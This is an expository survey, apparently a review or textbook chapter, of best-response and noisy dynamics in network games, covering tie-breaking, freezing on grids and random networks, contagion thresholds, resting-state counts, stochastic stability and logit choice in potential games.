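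When a coin toss breaks ties, some agents never settle on an action. Suppose an agent has two friends, each in a separate group of four people who all know one another. One group plays A and the other plays B. Each friend has three neighbours who agree with it, so it never switches, and neither does anyone else in the two groups. The agent in the middle is always tied, so it switches back and forth forever. Physicists call such agents "blinkers". *Equilibrium and dynamics of a three-state opinion model* (2022) found both blinkers and stuck agents in random networks of agents with three possible opinions. Both became rarer as the average number of neighbours rose.

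According to *Metastability in zero-temperature dynamics*, a regular network with a threshold of one half has no blinkers (agents who switch forever) if the degree is odd, so that ties cannot occur, or if tied agents keep their actions. If the degree is even and tied agents toss a coin, *Geometry and Dynamics in Zero Temperature Statistical Mechanics Models* (2010) proves that on an infinite regular tree, either some agent switches forever or everyone ends up with the same action.

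### Freezing on grids

On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, the tie rule determines whether a two-by-two square of A-players surrounded by B-players survives. Each member of the square has two neighbours playing A and two playing B, so all four are tied. If tied agents keep their actions, the square lasts forever. If they choose at random with equal probability, its corners switch between A and B until all four play B. The square cannot grow because each outside neighbour has only one neighbour playing A. If ties go to A, the square survives, but a similar square of B-players surrounded by A-players would vanish.

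*Metastability in zero-temperature dynamics* measured how much disagreement remains when agents start at random and revise one at a time. The figures for its two grids, together with those for the ring, are:

| Network and tie rule | Mismatched links at the end | Average switches per agent | Most switches by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, keep the current action | 18.4% | 0.16 | 1 |
| Square grid, keep the current action | 19.4% | 0.26 | 2 |
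| Honeycomb, no ties possible | 12.6% | 0.42 | 5 |

Removing ties does not guarantee agreement. On the honeycomb, every agent has three neighbours, so nobody is ever tied, but the dynamics still freeze. A hexagon of A-players is stable because each member has two neighbours in the hexagon and only one outside it.

Coin tosses leave much less disagreement on the square grid. *Fate of Zero-Temperature Ising Ferromagnets* reports that about three quarters of runs end in full agreement and about a quarter end with the grid divided into two stripes. An agent on a straight edge between stripes agrees with three of its four neighbours, so it is not tied and a coin toss cannot move it. On a wrap-around grid of 100 by 100 agents, two straight stripes leave only 1% of links mismatched. *Freezing in stripe states for kinetic Ising models* (Godrèche and Pleimling, 2018) notes that the chances of agreement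 and of freezing can be predicted from percolation theory, which studies when random clusters become large enough to span a grid.

Whether agents stop switching also depends on how many start with each action. Sundaramurthy and Stein, in *Zero Temperature Dynamics of 2D and 3D Ising Ferromagnets*, conclude that on grids in two and three dimensions, all agents eventually stop switching if more than half start with the same action, though they don't necessarily all agree. When the actions start with equal shares in three dimensions, their results fit the conjecture that some agents never stop switching.

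Gärtner and Zehmakan studied simultaneous revision on a wrap-around square grid where each agent starts blue with some probability and red otherwise. They compared two tie-breaking rules, keeping one's current colour and always choosing blue. Under both rules, the grid turns entirely red if the initial probability of blue is low enough and entirely blue if it is high enough. Both colours survive for a range of probabilities in between. The process takes at most a number of steps proportional to the number of agents.

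### Falling back on a private opinion

When agents break ties using their private opinions, ties can be the only way their private information reaches others. In *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs* by Mohan and Prałat (2023), each agent starts with a private opinion about which of two options is correct, with a somewhat better than even chance of being right. At first, no agent has announced an opinion. One randomly drawn agent at a time then announces the majority opinion among those its neighbours have announced, or its private opinion if there is a tie. An agent whose neighbours have not yet announced anything counts as tied.

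If everyone is linked to everyone else, only the first speaker uses its private opinion. The second speaker copies the first announcement, and so does everyone after that. If private opinions are right 60% of the time, the whole group is wrong 40% of the time. In sparse random networks, many agents speak before any of their neighbours do, so more agents announce their private opinions. Mohan and Prałat prove that a large, connected, sparse random network almost certainly ends up agreeing on the correct opinion. Unless the network is barely connected, it reaches agreement by the time everyone has spoken at least once, which takes about 7,000 steps for 1,000 agents.

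This does not work on a line. Bahrani and colleagues note that two adjacent agents with the same private opinion form a "road block" if they both speak before their other neighbours. From then on, each has a neighbour who agrees with it, so neither ever changes its announcement. Correct and incorrect opinions therefore both survive in a long line. On trees that grow by linking new agents preferentially to well-connected ones, Bahrani and colleagues prove that the majority almost certainly ends up correct.

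### Ties under imitation and fictitious play

The largest simulation study to vary the tie rule used imitation instead of best response. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran about 1.12 million simulations of 20 to 60 agents on a circle, who copied the action with the highest average payoff they could see. One action gave a higher payoff if everyone took it, and the other was risk dominant. When all agents played the same action, it was the higher-payoff one 55.9% of the time if ties were broken at random and 55.8% of the time if tied agents kept their actions. The difference was not statistically significant.

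This is weak evidence about best response. A tie under imitation requires the top earners on each action to have exactly the same average payoff. With the payoffs in the study, this could happen if the best-earning player of the efficient action matched 60% of its partners and the best-earning player of the other action matched half. Such ties are probably rare, whereas half of the best responders on a ring start out tied if the threshold is one half. The simulated agents also made mistakes 1% to 10% of the time, which would disturb many frozen patterns under either tie rule.

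Fictitious play, in which players respond to the full record of past actions, can be much more sensitive to ties. According to Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Miyasawa proved in 1961 that under a particular tie rule it reaches equilibrium in every two-player game with two actions per player. In 1996, Monderer and Sela found that it can fail to do so in some of these games under another rule.

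Moon shows that a tie-breaking rule can keep play from settling even when a player's actions always pay the same. Suppose a player has two such actions. If it always picks the first, the second action's share of its past play stays at zero, and if it tosses a coin, that share approaches one half. But the player could also play the second action until its share reaches two thirds, then the first until that share falls to one third, and so on. Every choice is still a best response, but the share keeps moving between one third and two thirds forever, with each swing taking twice as many rounds as the last.

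A better tie rule would fix this example, but not every game. Moon proves that in some zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who starts without a prior record never settles on a fixed mix of actions under any tie rule. The player's record gets ever closer to the set of equilibria but keeps moving among them.

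## Which final states are reached on different networks

A network can have millions of resting states, and which one the agents reach depends on the game, their starting actions and the network. Most simulations record only the final share of agents playing each action, not which agents play it.

### Shovelling drivers on a grid

Sysi-Aho and colleagues put 10,000 drivers on a wrap-around grid, gave each a random starting action and varied r, the temptation to stay in the car. This temptation is 0.2 if the effort of clearing the road is a third of the value of getting home, and 0.8 if it is eight ninths. The threshold is 1 − r, so a driver with eight neighbours shovels if fewer than 8(1 − r) of them do. That means at most six neighbours when r = 0.2, where 8(1 − r) is 6.4, and at most one when r = 0.8, where it is 1.6.

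About 70% of drivers ended up shovelling at r = 0.2 and about 30% at r = 0.8. If everyone played against everyone else, the shares would be 80% and 20%, so the grid reduces cooperation when the temptation is weak and increases it when the temptation is strong. Between these values of r, cooperation falls in steps. The drivers settled into irregular patterns that differed from run to run, but the share who shovelled hardly varied, even when more or fewer of them shovelled at the start.

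The conditions for a resting state limit this share. At most a share 1 − r of a shoveller's neighbours can shovel, and at least that share of a non-shoveller's neighbours must. Let F be the share of shovellers in the population, x the average share of shovellers around a shoveller, and y the average share around everyone else. Since all agents have the same number of neighbours,

F = Fx + (1 − F)y

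F is lowest when x = 0 and y = 1 − r, and highest when x = 1 − r and y = 1. This gives

(1 − r)/(2 − r) ≤ F ≤ 1/(1 + r)

At r = 0.2, F must be between 44% and 83%, and at r = 0.8 between 17% and 56%. Sysi-Aho and colleagues also constructed repeating patterns in which every agent with eight neighbours is content. These patterns have 67% to 80% shovellers at r = 0.2 and 22% to 33% at r = 0.8. The simulated shares fall within these narrower ranges.

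In Hauert and Doebeli's earlier version of this model, which used the replicator rule, cooperation died out above a certain level of temptation. This cannot happen under best response, because a driver with no shovelling neighbours always prefers to shovel. Every non-shoveller in a resting state therefore has at least one shovelling neighbour, and since each shoveller has eight neighbours, at least one driver in nine shovels. In *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) found a similar contrast in a game with three actions, using a noisy version of best response.

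### Starting from half and half

Roca and colleagues tested whether results like these depend on the network. They fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and varied S, which a cooperator earns against a defector, and T, which a defector earns against a cooperator. They used networks including grids, random networks, small-world networks and scale-free networks, in which a few agents (hubs) have very many links. When half of the agents cooperated at the start, the final share of cooperators was practically the same on every network as in a population where everyone plays everyone. The only differences were in the exact steps in the snowdrift game.

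Symmetry accounts for much of this agreement. If the two actions swap names, a threshold of 0.4 becomes a threshold of 0.6, but a half-and-half start stays the same. On any network, the average shares of cooperators at these two thresholds must therefore add up to 100%. Sysi-Aho and colleagues' 70% and 30% are an example, since their thresholds were 0.8 and 0.2. Roca and colleagues summarised each type of game by averaging cooperation over a square of payoff values. For coordination and snowdrift games, each square contains every threshold as often as its mirror image, so the average must be 50% on every network.

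If coordinating agents always end up agreeing, symmetry also means that the change from universal defection to universal cooperation must occur at a threshold of one half. The simulations therefore show that agents nearly always agree on these networks, but starting with an even split between the two actions could not have revealed a network that favours one of them.

The network matters much more under imitation than under best response. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a review of work on both kinds of rule, reports that hubs greatly increase cooperation in snowdrift games under the replicator rule. A cooperating hub earns a lot because it has many links, so its neighbours copy it and it earns more still. Best responders ignore what their neighbours earn, so a hub's high payoff does not influence them. Grids where neighbours are often linked to each other also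 favour cooperation in stag hunts under the replicator rule. Under imitate-the-best, these grids can sustain cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas too.

### Starting from one third

The network has a clearer effect when only a third of the agents cooperate at the start. In a stag hunt where everyone plays everyone, cooperation then takes over only if the threshold is below one third. Roca and colleagues found that on grids where each agent has four or six neighbours, cooperation took over at any threshold below one half, just as it did when half the agents cooperated at the start. When two thirds cooperated at the start, grids helped defection to the same extent.

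On a grid with eight neighbours, some runs ended with both actions present. To see why, suppose a straight front separates a region of cooperators from a region of defectors. A defector at the front has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones. It would earn 3 + 5S by cooperating and earns 3T by defecting, so it switches if

S > 3(T − 1)/5

A cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours. It earns 5 + 3S and would earn 5T by defecting, so it switches if

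S < 5(T − 1)/3

Between these values, neither side advances. In terms of the threshold, a straight front stands still if the threshold is between 3/8 and 5/8.

Fronts are rarely perfectly straight, however. If the cooperators' region extends one column further in some rows than in others, there is a kink where the two parts of the front meet. The defector in the corner of the kink has four cooperating neighbours. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, so an agent needs at least four cooperating neighbours to cooperate:

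| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector at a straight front | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | Defect |
| Cooperator at a straight front | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Defector at a kink | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Cooperate |

When the defector at the kink switches, the kink moves by one row and the next defector is in the same situation, so the front advances until no kinks are left. Diagonal fronts also do not move at this threshold, since a defector next to one has three cooperating neighbours. A cluster with only straight and diagonal sides therefore stops growing unless another cluster runs into it.

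In Roca and colleagues' simulations with these payoffs, isolated cooperators died out first and the larger clusters then grew. In some runs the clusters merged and took over the grid, while in others they got stuck. On larger grids, the proportion of runs that got stuck became negligible.

When each agent has four neighbours, a defector next to a diagonal front has two cooperating neighbours, so the front advances at any threshold below one half. This makes clusters less likely to stop growing.

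Random and scale-free networks also favoured cooperation slightly when a third of agents cooperated at the start. Roca and colleagues could not explain this, but it may be partly because the number of cooperating neighbours must be a whole number. At a threshold of 0.35, an agent with eight neighbours needs at least three who cooperate. If a third of the population cooperates at random, 53% of these agents have at least three, so cooperation initially grows. If everyone played everyone, all agents would defect, because the share of cooperators they saw would be one third, which is below the threshold.

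### How far a small group can spread its action

Morris asked whether an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population in which each agent has finitely many neighbours. The contagion threshold of a network is the highest threshold at which an action can spread this way from some finite group.

On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, the contagion threshold is 1/4. An agent just outside a rectangle drawn around the initial group has at most one neighbour inside it, so if agents need two A-playing neighbours to adopt A, A can never leave the rectangle. If one is enough, A spreads everywhere. With eight neighbours, an agent just outside the rectangle has at most three neighbours inside, and the contagion threshold is 3/8, which is also the threshold below which straight fronts advance.

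The contagion threshold cannot exceed one half on any network. Suppose the threshold is above one half, and let the initial group stay at A permanently, which can only help A to spread. Every agent who joins has more neighbours playing A than playing B, so its switch reduces the number of mismatched links. Only finitely many links are mismatched at the start, so only finitely many agents can join.

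Cohesive groups of B-players, whose members have most of their links within their group, stop A from spreading. At a threshold of 0.4, agents stay at B if at least 60% of their neighbours do. A group in which everyone has at least 60% of their neighbours inside the group can therefore stay at B forever, whatever the rest of the population does. Conversely, if A stops spreading, each remaining B-player must have at least 60% of its neighbours among the other remaining B-players, so they form such a group. A therefore spreads from an initial group to everyone else exactly when no group outside the initial one is this cohesive.

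### A few A-players scattered over an infinite grid

An action that cannot spread from any finite group may still take over if a small share of agents scattered across the network start with it. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2013), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, studied an infinite square grid with four neighbours per agent and its equivalents in other dimensions. Agents revise one at a time, and each starts at A with the same probability, independently of the others. If the threshold is below one half, A takes over from any starting probability above zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.45 and 10% of agents starting at A, all agents on the grid end up at A, whereas all would end up at B if everyone played everyone.

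In two dimensions, the proof divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and changes every A-player to B unless its whole block plays A. In a coordination game, this can only make it harder for A to spread. Each remaining A-player has at least two A-playing neighbours out of four, which is above the threshold, so it never switches to B. If all agents in the blocks to the left of and below a given block play A, the agent in its lower left corner has two A-playing neighbours and switches to A. The two agents next to it in the block can then switch too, followed by the fourth.

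The blocks that eventually fill with A-players therefore include every block that would become occupied in a version of bootstrap percolation, a process in which a site becomes permanently occupied once enough of its neighbours are occupied. Schonmann had already proved that such a process fills an infinite grid from any positive starting density.

This is consistent with the contagion threshold of 1/4. A single cluster cannot grow beyond the rectangle around it on its own, but on an infinite grid it can join with other clusters. The longer a rectangle's sides, the more likely it is that one of them touches a small group of A-players, from which A can spread along the whole side. Somewhere on the grid there is a rectangle large enough to keep growing.

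A finite grid may not contain such a rectangle. If 10% of agents start as A-players, a grid of 300 by 300 has on average only nine two-by-two squares of them at first. In a simulation by Evilsizor and Lanchier on a grid of this size, the process stopped with separate rectangles of A-players surrounded by B-players. They warn that such pictures are misleading, but the finite result may be the relevant one for a town or an online community. The theorem gives no estimate of how long A takes to spread.

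The network can affect which action wins, even though the half-and-half simulations might suggest otherwise. On grids, an action that starts in the minority can win when it would lose if everyone played everyone.

### Agreement on random networks

In *Best response dynamics on random graphs* (2022), Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis studied networks in which each pair of agents is linked with the same probability. Agents start at A or B with equal probability and all revise at the same time. If the average degree is at least a large enough multiple of √n, where n is the number of agents, everyone very probably plays the same action within four rounds. In an anti-coordination game, they then all keep switching between A and B, which can happen because they revise simultaneously.

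If the threshold is not one half, agents on much sparser networks agree after a single round. Someone with 1,000 neighbours nearly always sees between 45% and 55% of them playing A, so at a threshold of 0.4 almost everyone chooses A in a coordination game. An average degree proportional to ln n is enough for every agent to choose A.

On even sparser networks, small structures that Chellig and colleagues call blocking stars can prevent agreement. At a threshold of 0.4, a blocking star can consist of a central agent and two of its three neighbours, if those two have no other links. If all three members of the star start at B, they stay there, because at most one third of the central agent's neighbours play A, which is below the threshold, and the two outer agents copy the central agent.

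Chellig and colleagues calculate when such stars disappear from the network's largest connected part. For coordination games with a threshold of 0.4, this happens at an average degree of about

(ln n)/3 + ln ln n

For a million agents, the formula gives an average degree of about seven. The largest connected part of the network almost certainly agrees if the average degree is well above this value, and almost certainly does not if the average degree is well below it. Even when agreement fails, all but a small fraction of agents play the same action, provided the average degree is large. A simulation that records only the share of A-players could easily miss the few who disagree.

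### When agents need a fixed number of neighbours

In most of the games so far, an agent's threshold is a share of its neighbours, so an agent with 100 neighbours needs ten times as many A-players as an agent with ten. *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games* studies a coordination game in which a cooperator's payoff is α for each cooperating neighbour, minus 1/2, and a defector's payoff is zero. An agent therefore cooperates if the number of its neighbours who cooperate exceeds 1/(2α), whatever its degree. At α = 0.12 it needs five, so an agent with four neighbours can never cooperate in equilibrium, whereas a hub with 100 neighbours needs only 5% of them to cooperate.

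The shape of the network visibly affects cooperation in this game even when half of the agents cooperate at the start. On random networks, agents have similar degrees, so cooperation appears suddenly as α rises. On scale-free networks, it increases gradually because hubs start to cooperate at much lower values of α than other agents. An approximate calculation suggests that some cooperation survives in an infinitely large scale-free network however small α is.

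The paper also studies the best-shot game, in which an agent contributes only if none of its neighbours do. For random networks with average degree m, the share of contributors x is approximately the solution of x = e^(−mx), which is about 30% for m = 4 and 19% for m = 9. Scale-free networks have more contributors than random networks with the same number of links because more of their agents have few neighbours, and an agent with few neighbours is less likely to have one who contributes.

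Roca and colleagues' conclusion should therefore not be extended to decisions with a fixed cost, such as buying a device that becomes more useful with each friend who has one.

### How many resting states there are

Xia and colleagues counted resting states by checking every possible state of networks with 30 agents and an average degree of four. Small changes in the network could change the number of resting states by orders of magnitude. When more of an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, coordination games had fewer resting states and anti-coordination games had more. Networks with large hubs had few resting states in either type of game, because the hubs largely determine what everyone else does.

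The number of resting states was related to the network's average path length, which is the average number of links separating two agents. It rose with path length in anti-coordination games and was highest at intermediate path lengths in coordination games.

A simple family of networks shows how this can happen. Take a row of hubs, each linked to the next, and give every hub the same number of outer agents who have no other links. The two hubs at the ends have one extra outer agent each. For 50 agents and a threshold of 0.37, the numbers of resting states are:

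| Hubs | Outer agents per hub (except at the ends) | Coordination | Anti-coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 256 | 256 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,081 | 1,705 |
| 16 | 2 | 10,252 | 19,513 |
| 24 | 1 | 150,050 | 150,050 |
| 48 | 0 | 2 | 1,221,537 |

In a coordination game, outer agents copy their hub. A hub with five outer agents has enough support to keep its action whatever the neighbouring hubs do. Each of the eight hubs can therefore play either action, which gives 2⁸ = 256 resting states. More hubs allow more combinations, although hubs with fewer outer agents also need some support from each other. Once there are no outer agents except at the ends, the network is the line of 50 agents mentioned earlier, which has only two resting states at this threshold.

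Agents reach some of these states more often than others. In simulations of coordination games with a threshold of 0.37, agents most often reached the state in which everyone played A. So even if a coordination game has many resting states, its outcome may be fairly predictable. In anti-coordination games, no single state dominated unless the network had hubs, in which case the hubs usually played one action and the other agents played the other.

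The network can also determine who plays A without affecting how many agents do. Xia and colleagues describe an anti-coordination game between two groups in which each agent is linked to every agent in the other group and to none in its own. If each group has ten agents, with a threshold of 0.95 on the left and 0.05 on the right, the state in which the left group plays B and the right group plays A is at rest.

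If one link is added between two agents on the left, each of them has 10 A-playing neighbours out of 11, or 91%. This is below 95%, so the first of them to revise switches to A. Everyone on the right now has one A-player among ten neighbours, or 10%, which is above 5%, so they start switching to B. The rest of the left group then switches to A. In the end, all 20 agents have changed their action, and half of them play A, as before.

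### How long it takes to settle

Path length also affects how long agents take to settle, which Xia and colleagues measured by the total number of switches. In their model networks, coordinating agents switched more when paths were longer, while anti-coordinating agents switched less.

On a long line, a coordinating agent may have to switch twice. In a stretch playing A B A B A, the middle agent can switch to B because both of its neighbours play B, and then switch back once A has spread to both neighbours. Anti-coordinating agents can often settle locally. If five agents in a row all play A, they stop switching as soon as the second and fourth have changed to B.

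Xia and colleagues then simulated both games on 20 real networks with 16 to 39 members, including a karate club, Mexican political elites and a group of zebras. Here they measured time as the average number of chances to revise per agent. The correlation between average path length and settling time was 0.87 for coordination games and −0.48 for anti-coordination games, so path length accounts for about 76% of the variation in settling time in coordination games but only 23% in anti-coordination games.

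These correlations do not show that path length causes the differences, because average degree also varied across the 20 networks, from 3.55 to 22.25. In a group of 30 where everyone has 20 neighbours, paths are necessarily short, but agents also see nearly the same share of A-players, which on its own would help coordinating agents settle quickly. The model networks separate the two effects because their path lengths differ while their average degree is always about four. They show the same opposite trends, but each has only 30 agents, so it is unclear how well path length would predict settling times in a network of thousands.

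## The effect of occasional mistakes

Without mistakes, a network stays in the first resting state it reaches. But a revising agent may pick the wrong action by accident, as an experiment, or because it is new and doesn't know what the others have been doing. If this happens with some small probability ε, no state is final, since some sequence of mistakes can lead from any state to any other. In the long run, the share of time the network spends in each state doesn't depend on where it started.

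On a path of four agents with a = 2, d = 1 and b = c = 0, where one randomly drawn agent revises at a time, one mistake can be enough to leave all B. If agent 2 errs, agents 1 and 3 both want to follow it, and the chance that one of them revises before agent 2 is 2/3. Leaving all A takes at least two mistakes, because after one, two adjacent agents still play A and keep each other there. If agents err in 1% of revisions, the move from all B to all A takes roughly 170 revisions on average, and the move back roughly 20,000. The network therefore spends a little under 1% of its time around all B, and halving the error rate ε roughly halves that share.

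Economists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. On this path, only the state in which everyone plays A is stochastically stable. Blume warns against reading too much into such results, since at any fixed error rate the population never settles, and from time to time nearly everyone plays the other action. Blume's results hold if the mistakes fade out slowly enough, but not if they fade quickly.

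### Risk dominance

In coordination games, the risk-dominant action usually prevails in the long run. In the students' stag hunt, that action is B, which earns 3.5 on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play A or B, while A earns 3. In general, A is risk dominant if a + b > c + d, or equivalently if a − c > d − b.

In the stag hunt, players earn more when both choose A than when both choose the other action, so a process that favours the risk-dominant action can leave everyone worse off. From here on, A instead stands for the risk-dominant action, and its threshold q is below one half.

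### When everyone meets everyone

Weidenholzer illustrates Kandori, Mailath and Rob's 1993 model, in which anyone can meet anyone, with 101 agents and a threshold of 2/5. When everyone plays B, 40 agents must play A by mistake before the others become indifferent and may switch, while the reverse move from everyone playing A takes 60 mistakes. As the mistake probability ε shrinks, 60 mistakes become far less likely than 40, so only the state where everyone plays A is stochastically stable. With N agents and a threshold of q, the two numbers are about q(N − 1) and (1 − q)(N − 1), so in any large enough population only the state where everyone plays the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable.

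The wait can be extremely long, however. Suppose the 101 agents revise one at a time and err 1% of the time. At all B, each agent's latest choice is a mistake with probability 1%, and the chance that at least 40 of them are mistakes at a given moment is about 1 in 10⁵². Even if agents err 10% of the time, the chance is only about 1 in 200 trillion. The expected wait is of order ε^(−q(N − 1)), so it grows exponentially with the population. Kandori, Mailath and Rob give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent experiments by individuals will not displace it in any reasonable time. Ellison concludes that history largely determines what people do in large populations of this kind.

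### Ellison's ring

On Ellison's ring, a threshold below one half has the same effect as breaking ties in favour of A. If each agent has one neighbour on either side, two adjacent A-players keep each other playing A, and the agents next to them switch in turn until everyone plays A.

A single mistake can move the network from all B to all A. On the path of four, for example, this happens with probability 2/3 if agent 2 errs. Returning to all B would take mistakes by at least half of the agents, because the mistakes would have to break up every adjacent pair of A-players.

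With h neighbours on each side, h adjacent A-players can start the spread, and leaving all A takes at least one mistake for every h + 1 agents. For 101 agents and a threshold of 2/5, the numbers of mistakes compare as follows:

| Who meets whom | From all B to all A | From all A to all B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 40 | 60 |
| Ring with eight neighbours each | At most 4 | At least 21 |
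| Ring with two neighbours each | 1 | At least 51 |

According to Weidenholzer, the expected wait on the ring is of order ε^(−h), which does not depend on the number of agents. A has further to spread on a larger ring, but a larger ring also produces more mistakes, so A starts spreading in more places at once.

A rough calculation for two neighbours each shows the effect. An agent starts a lasting cluster of A-players at a rate of about 2ε/3 per revision, and each cluster then grows by about two agents in the time it takes everyone to revise once. After t revisions per agent, the share of the ring that A has not yet reached is about

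e^(−(2ε/3)t²)

At ε = 1%, A reaches half of the ring after about ten revisions per agent and 99% of it after about 26, whether the ring has a thousand agents or a million.

People seem to behave similarly. *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment in which subjects around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant action, while subjects in fixed groups of three quickly settled on the one that paid more.

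### Other mistakes, games and networks

So far, every mistake has been equally likely. Bergin and Lipman showed that the long-run state can change if mistakes are more common in some states than in others. Suppose that agents err with probability ε at all A but ε² at all B, perhaps because they are more satisfied there. One mistake at all B is then as unlikely as two ordinary mistakes. When everyone meets everyone, the 40 mistakes needed to leave all B are as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, while leaving all A still takes 60, so all B becomes the long-run state. On the ring with two neighbours each, leaving all B is as unlikely as two ordinary mistakes, while leaving all A takes at least 51, so all A remains the long-run state.

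In *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks*, Opolot (2016) keeps the error rate fixed and lets the population grow, instead of letting mistakes become rarer. An action that can spread contagiously from a small group then prevails in large populations under many models of mistakes, as long as individual error rates do not depend on the population's size.

With more than two actions, different ones can prevail on a ring and in a fully connected population. Young's three-action game, in which action 2 is the compromise, is an example. In a fully connected population, two fifths of the agents must err to replace action 2 with action 3. The reverse change needs only three eighths to err by playing action 1, because action 2 then becomes the best response for everyone else. Action 2 therefore prevails when such a population is large.

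On the ring where each agent has two neighbours, an agent with one neighbour playing action 2 and the other playing action 3 earns 13 from action 3 and 12 from action 2. One mistake can therefore move everyone from action 2 to action 3, while leaving action 3 takes at least two mistakes, so agents play action 3 most of the time in the long run when mistakes are rare.

When there are two actions and mistakes are equally likely everywhere, the state in which everyone plays the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable on any network. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, credits Peski with proving this in 2010, which settled a long-open question. Suppose A is risk-dominant, with a threshold of 0.4. An agent then leaves A only if more than 60% of its neighbours play B, but leaves B as soon as more than 40% play A. So if some sequence of mistakes and best responses leads from all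 A to all B, swapping the two actions gives a route from all B to all A that needs no more mistakes. Newton shows that the result also holds when agents follow different rules, provided each rule has this bias towards A.

In a star network, one mistake by the centre can switch the whole network from A to B or from B to A, because the outer agents may all copy the centre before it revises again. All A and all B are therefore both stochastically stable, even if A is much better than B.

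### When costly mistakes are rarer

It seems unrealistic that the centre of a star should be as likely to make a very costly mistake as a cheap one. In Blume's logit model, the probability of a mistake depends on its cost. If A would earn an agent U_A in total and B would earn it U_B, given its neighbours' current actions, then

probability of choosing A = e^(βU_A) / (e^(βU_A) + e^(βU_B))

The number β measures how closely the agent follows its payoffs. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows the rule approaches best response. For a middle agent on the path of four, with β = 2, the probabilities are:

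| Neighbours | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 4 | 0 | 0.03% |
| One plays A, one plays B | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| Both play B | 0 | 2 | 1.8% |

If one randomly drawn agent revises at a time and the game has a potential, there is an exact formula for the long run. Let Φ be the potential measured in payoffs, so that each switch changes Φ by exactly what the switching agent gains. For a two-action game on a network, this is Hoefer and Suri's version, with a − c for each link between A-players and d − b for each link between B-players. The long-run share of time in a state x is

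e^(βΦ(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(βΦ) over all states. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) writes the formula with a minus sign because its potential is a cost.

When two states differ only in whether one agent plays A or B, the chance of drawing that agent is the same in both. Once drawn, the agent chooses A or B with probabilities in the ratio e^(βU_A) to e^(βU_B). Since U_A − U_B equals the difference in potential between the two states, this is also the ratio of their values of e^(βΦ). If the network divides its time between the states in that ratio, it moves from the first to the second as often as it moves back. This holds for every such pair, so the share of time spent in each state does not change.

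On the path of four, Φ is 6 at all A and 3 at all B, which gives these shares of time:

| β | All A | All B | Mixed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| 2 | 96% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

As β grows, the network spends almost all its time in the states of highest potential. In a coordination game on a connected network, the potential is highest when everyone plays the risk-dominant action, so under logit choice everyone plays A almost all the time, even in the star. In an anti-coordination game with a threshold of one half, the potential is highest in the states with the most mismatched links. Reaching such a state can again take very long, since finding one on a large network is a hard computational problem.

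*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that the formula also approximately describes long-run play in games that nearly have a potential, if it uses the potential of a nearby game.

### When several agents revise at once

*The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) shows that if several agents can revise in the same step, the process need not select the states of highest potential.

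Consider three agents who are all linked to each other and earn 1 for each neighbour playing the other action. The potential is highest when they split two against one, as in A A B. The B-player is then content, and each A-player is tied. If one agent revises at a time and β is very high, the network only moves between such splits. But if each agent revises independently with probability p, both A-players may revise and switch together, which happens with probability p²/4, and then all three play B. From there, the chance of returning to a split is 3p(1 − p) per step. As β grows, the share of time in which all three play the same action approaches

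p / (12 − 11p)

This is 8% at p = 0.5 and 43% at p = 0.9, even though these states have the lowest potential and every agent in them would gain by switching.

The example is a small case of a construction by Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, where jobs choose between machines and each wants a machine with little work. When jobs revise independently and sometimes make mistakes, every allocation can be stochastically stable, including the one that puts all the jobs on one machine. With ten machines, the busiest machine can then have almost ten times as much work as under the best allocation. In an ordinary equilibrium, it has at most about 1.8 times as much. Logit choice, which also allows mistakes, lowers this to at most 1.5 times when jobs revise one at a time.

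Penna also notes that the set of stochastically stable states is the same for every p between 0 and 1. This makes the concept a crude guide to how often a state occurs. With three agents and p = 0.001, the dynamics spend only 0.008% of the time in states where everyone plays the same action, but these states still count as stochastically stable, as they do at p = 0.9.

Ties are not essential to the problem. Suppose three agents always earn the same amount as each other, depending on how many of them play B:

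| Number playing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each agent | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 9 |

The common payoff is the potential, so when one agent revises at a time, the process selects the state in which every agent plays A. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer compare routes under other revision processes by adding up the payoff each revising agent gives up at each step by not best-responding to the state before that step. The probability of a route with total W shrinks like e^(−βW) as β grows.

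If two agents can revise at once, both may switch from A to B. Each forgoes only 0.5, because switching alone would have lowered the payoff from 10 to 9.5. Together they lower it to 0, and the third agent's best response is then B. The payoffs forgone in leaving all A therefore total 1. The total for leaving all B is 9, since the first agent to switch lowers the payoff from 9 to 0. As β grows, the agents spend almost all their time in the state where everyone plays B, which has the lower potential and gives everyone a lower payoff.

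### When the potential still decides

*Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) examines how far the assumptions can be relaxed. One result assumes that best responses by one agent at a time can lead from every state to an equilibrium, that every pure equilibrium is strict, and that each agent sometimes revises alone. All stochastically stable states are then equilibria, even if agents sometimes revise together. This rules out outcomes like three tied agents all ending up at B, but it does not guarantee the equilibrium with the highest potential. The last example meets all three conditions and still ends at the worse equilibrium.

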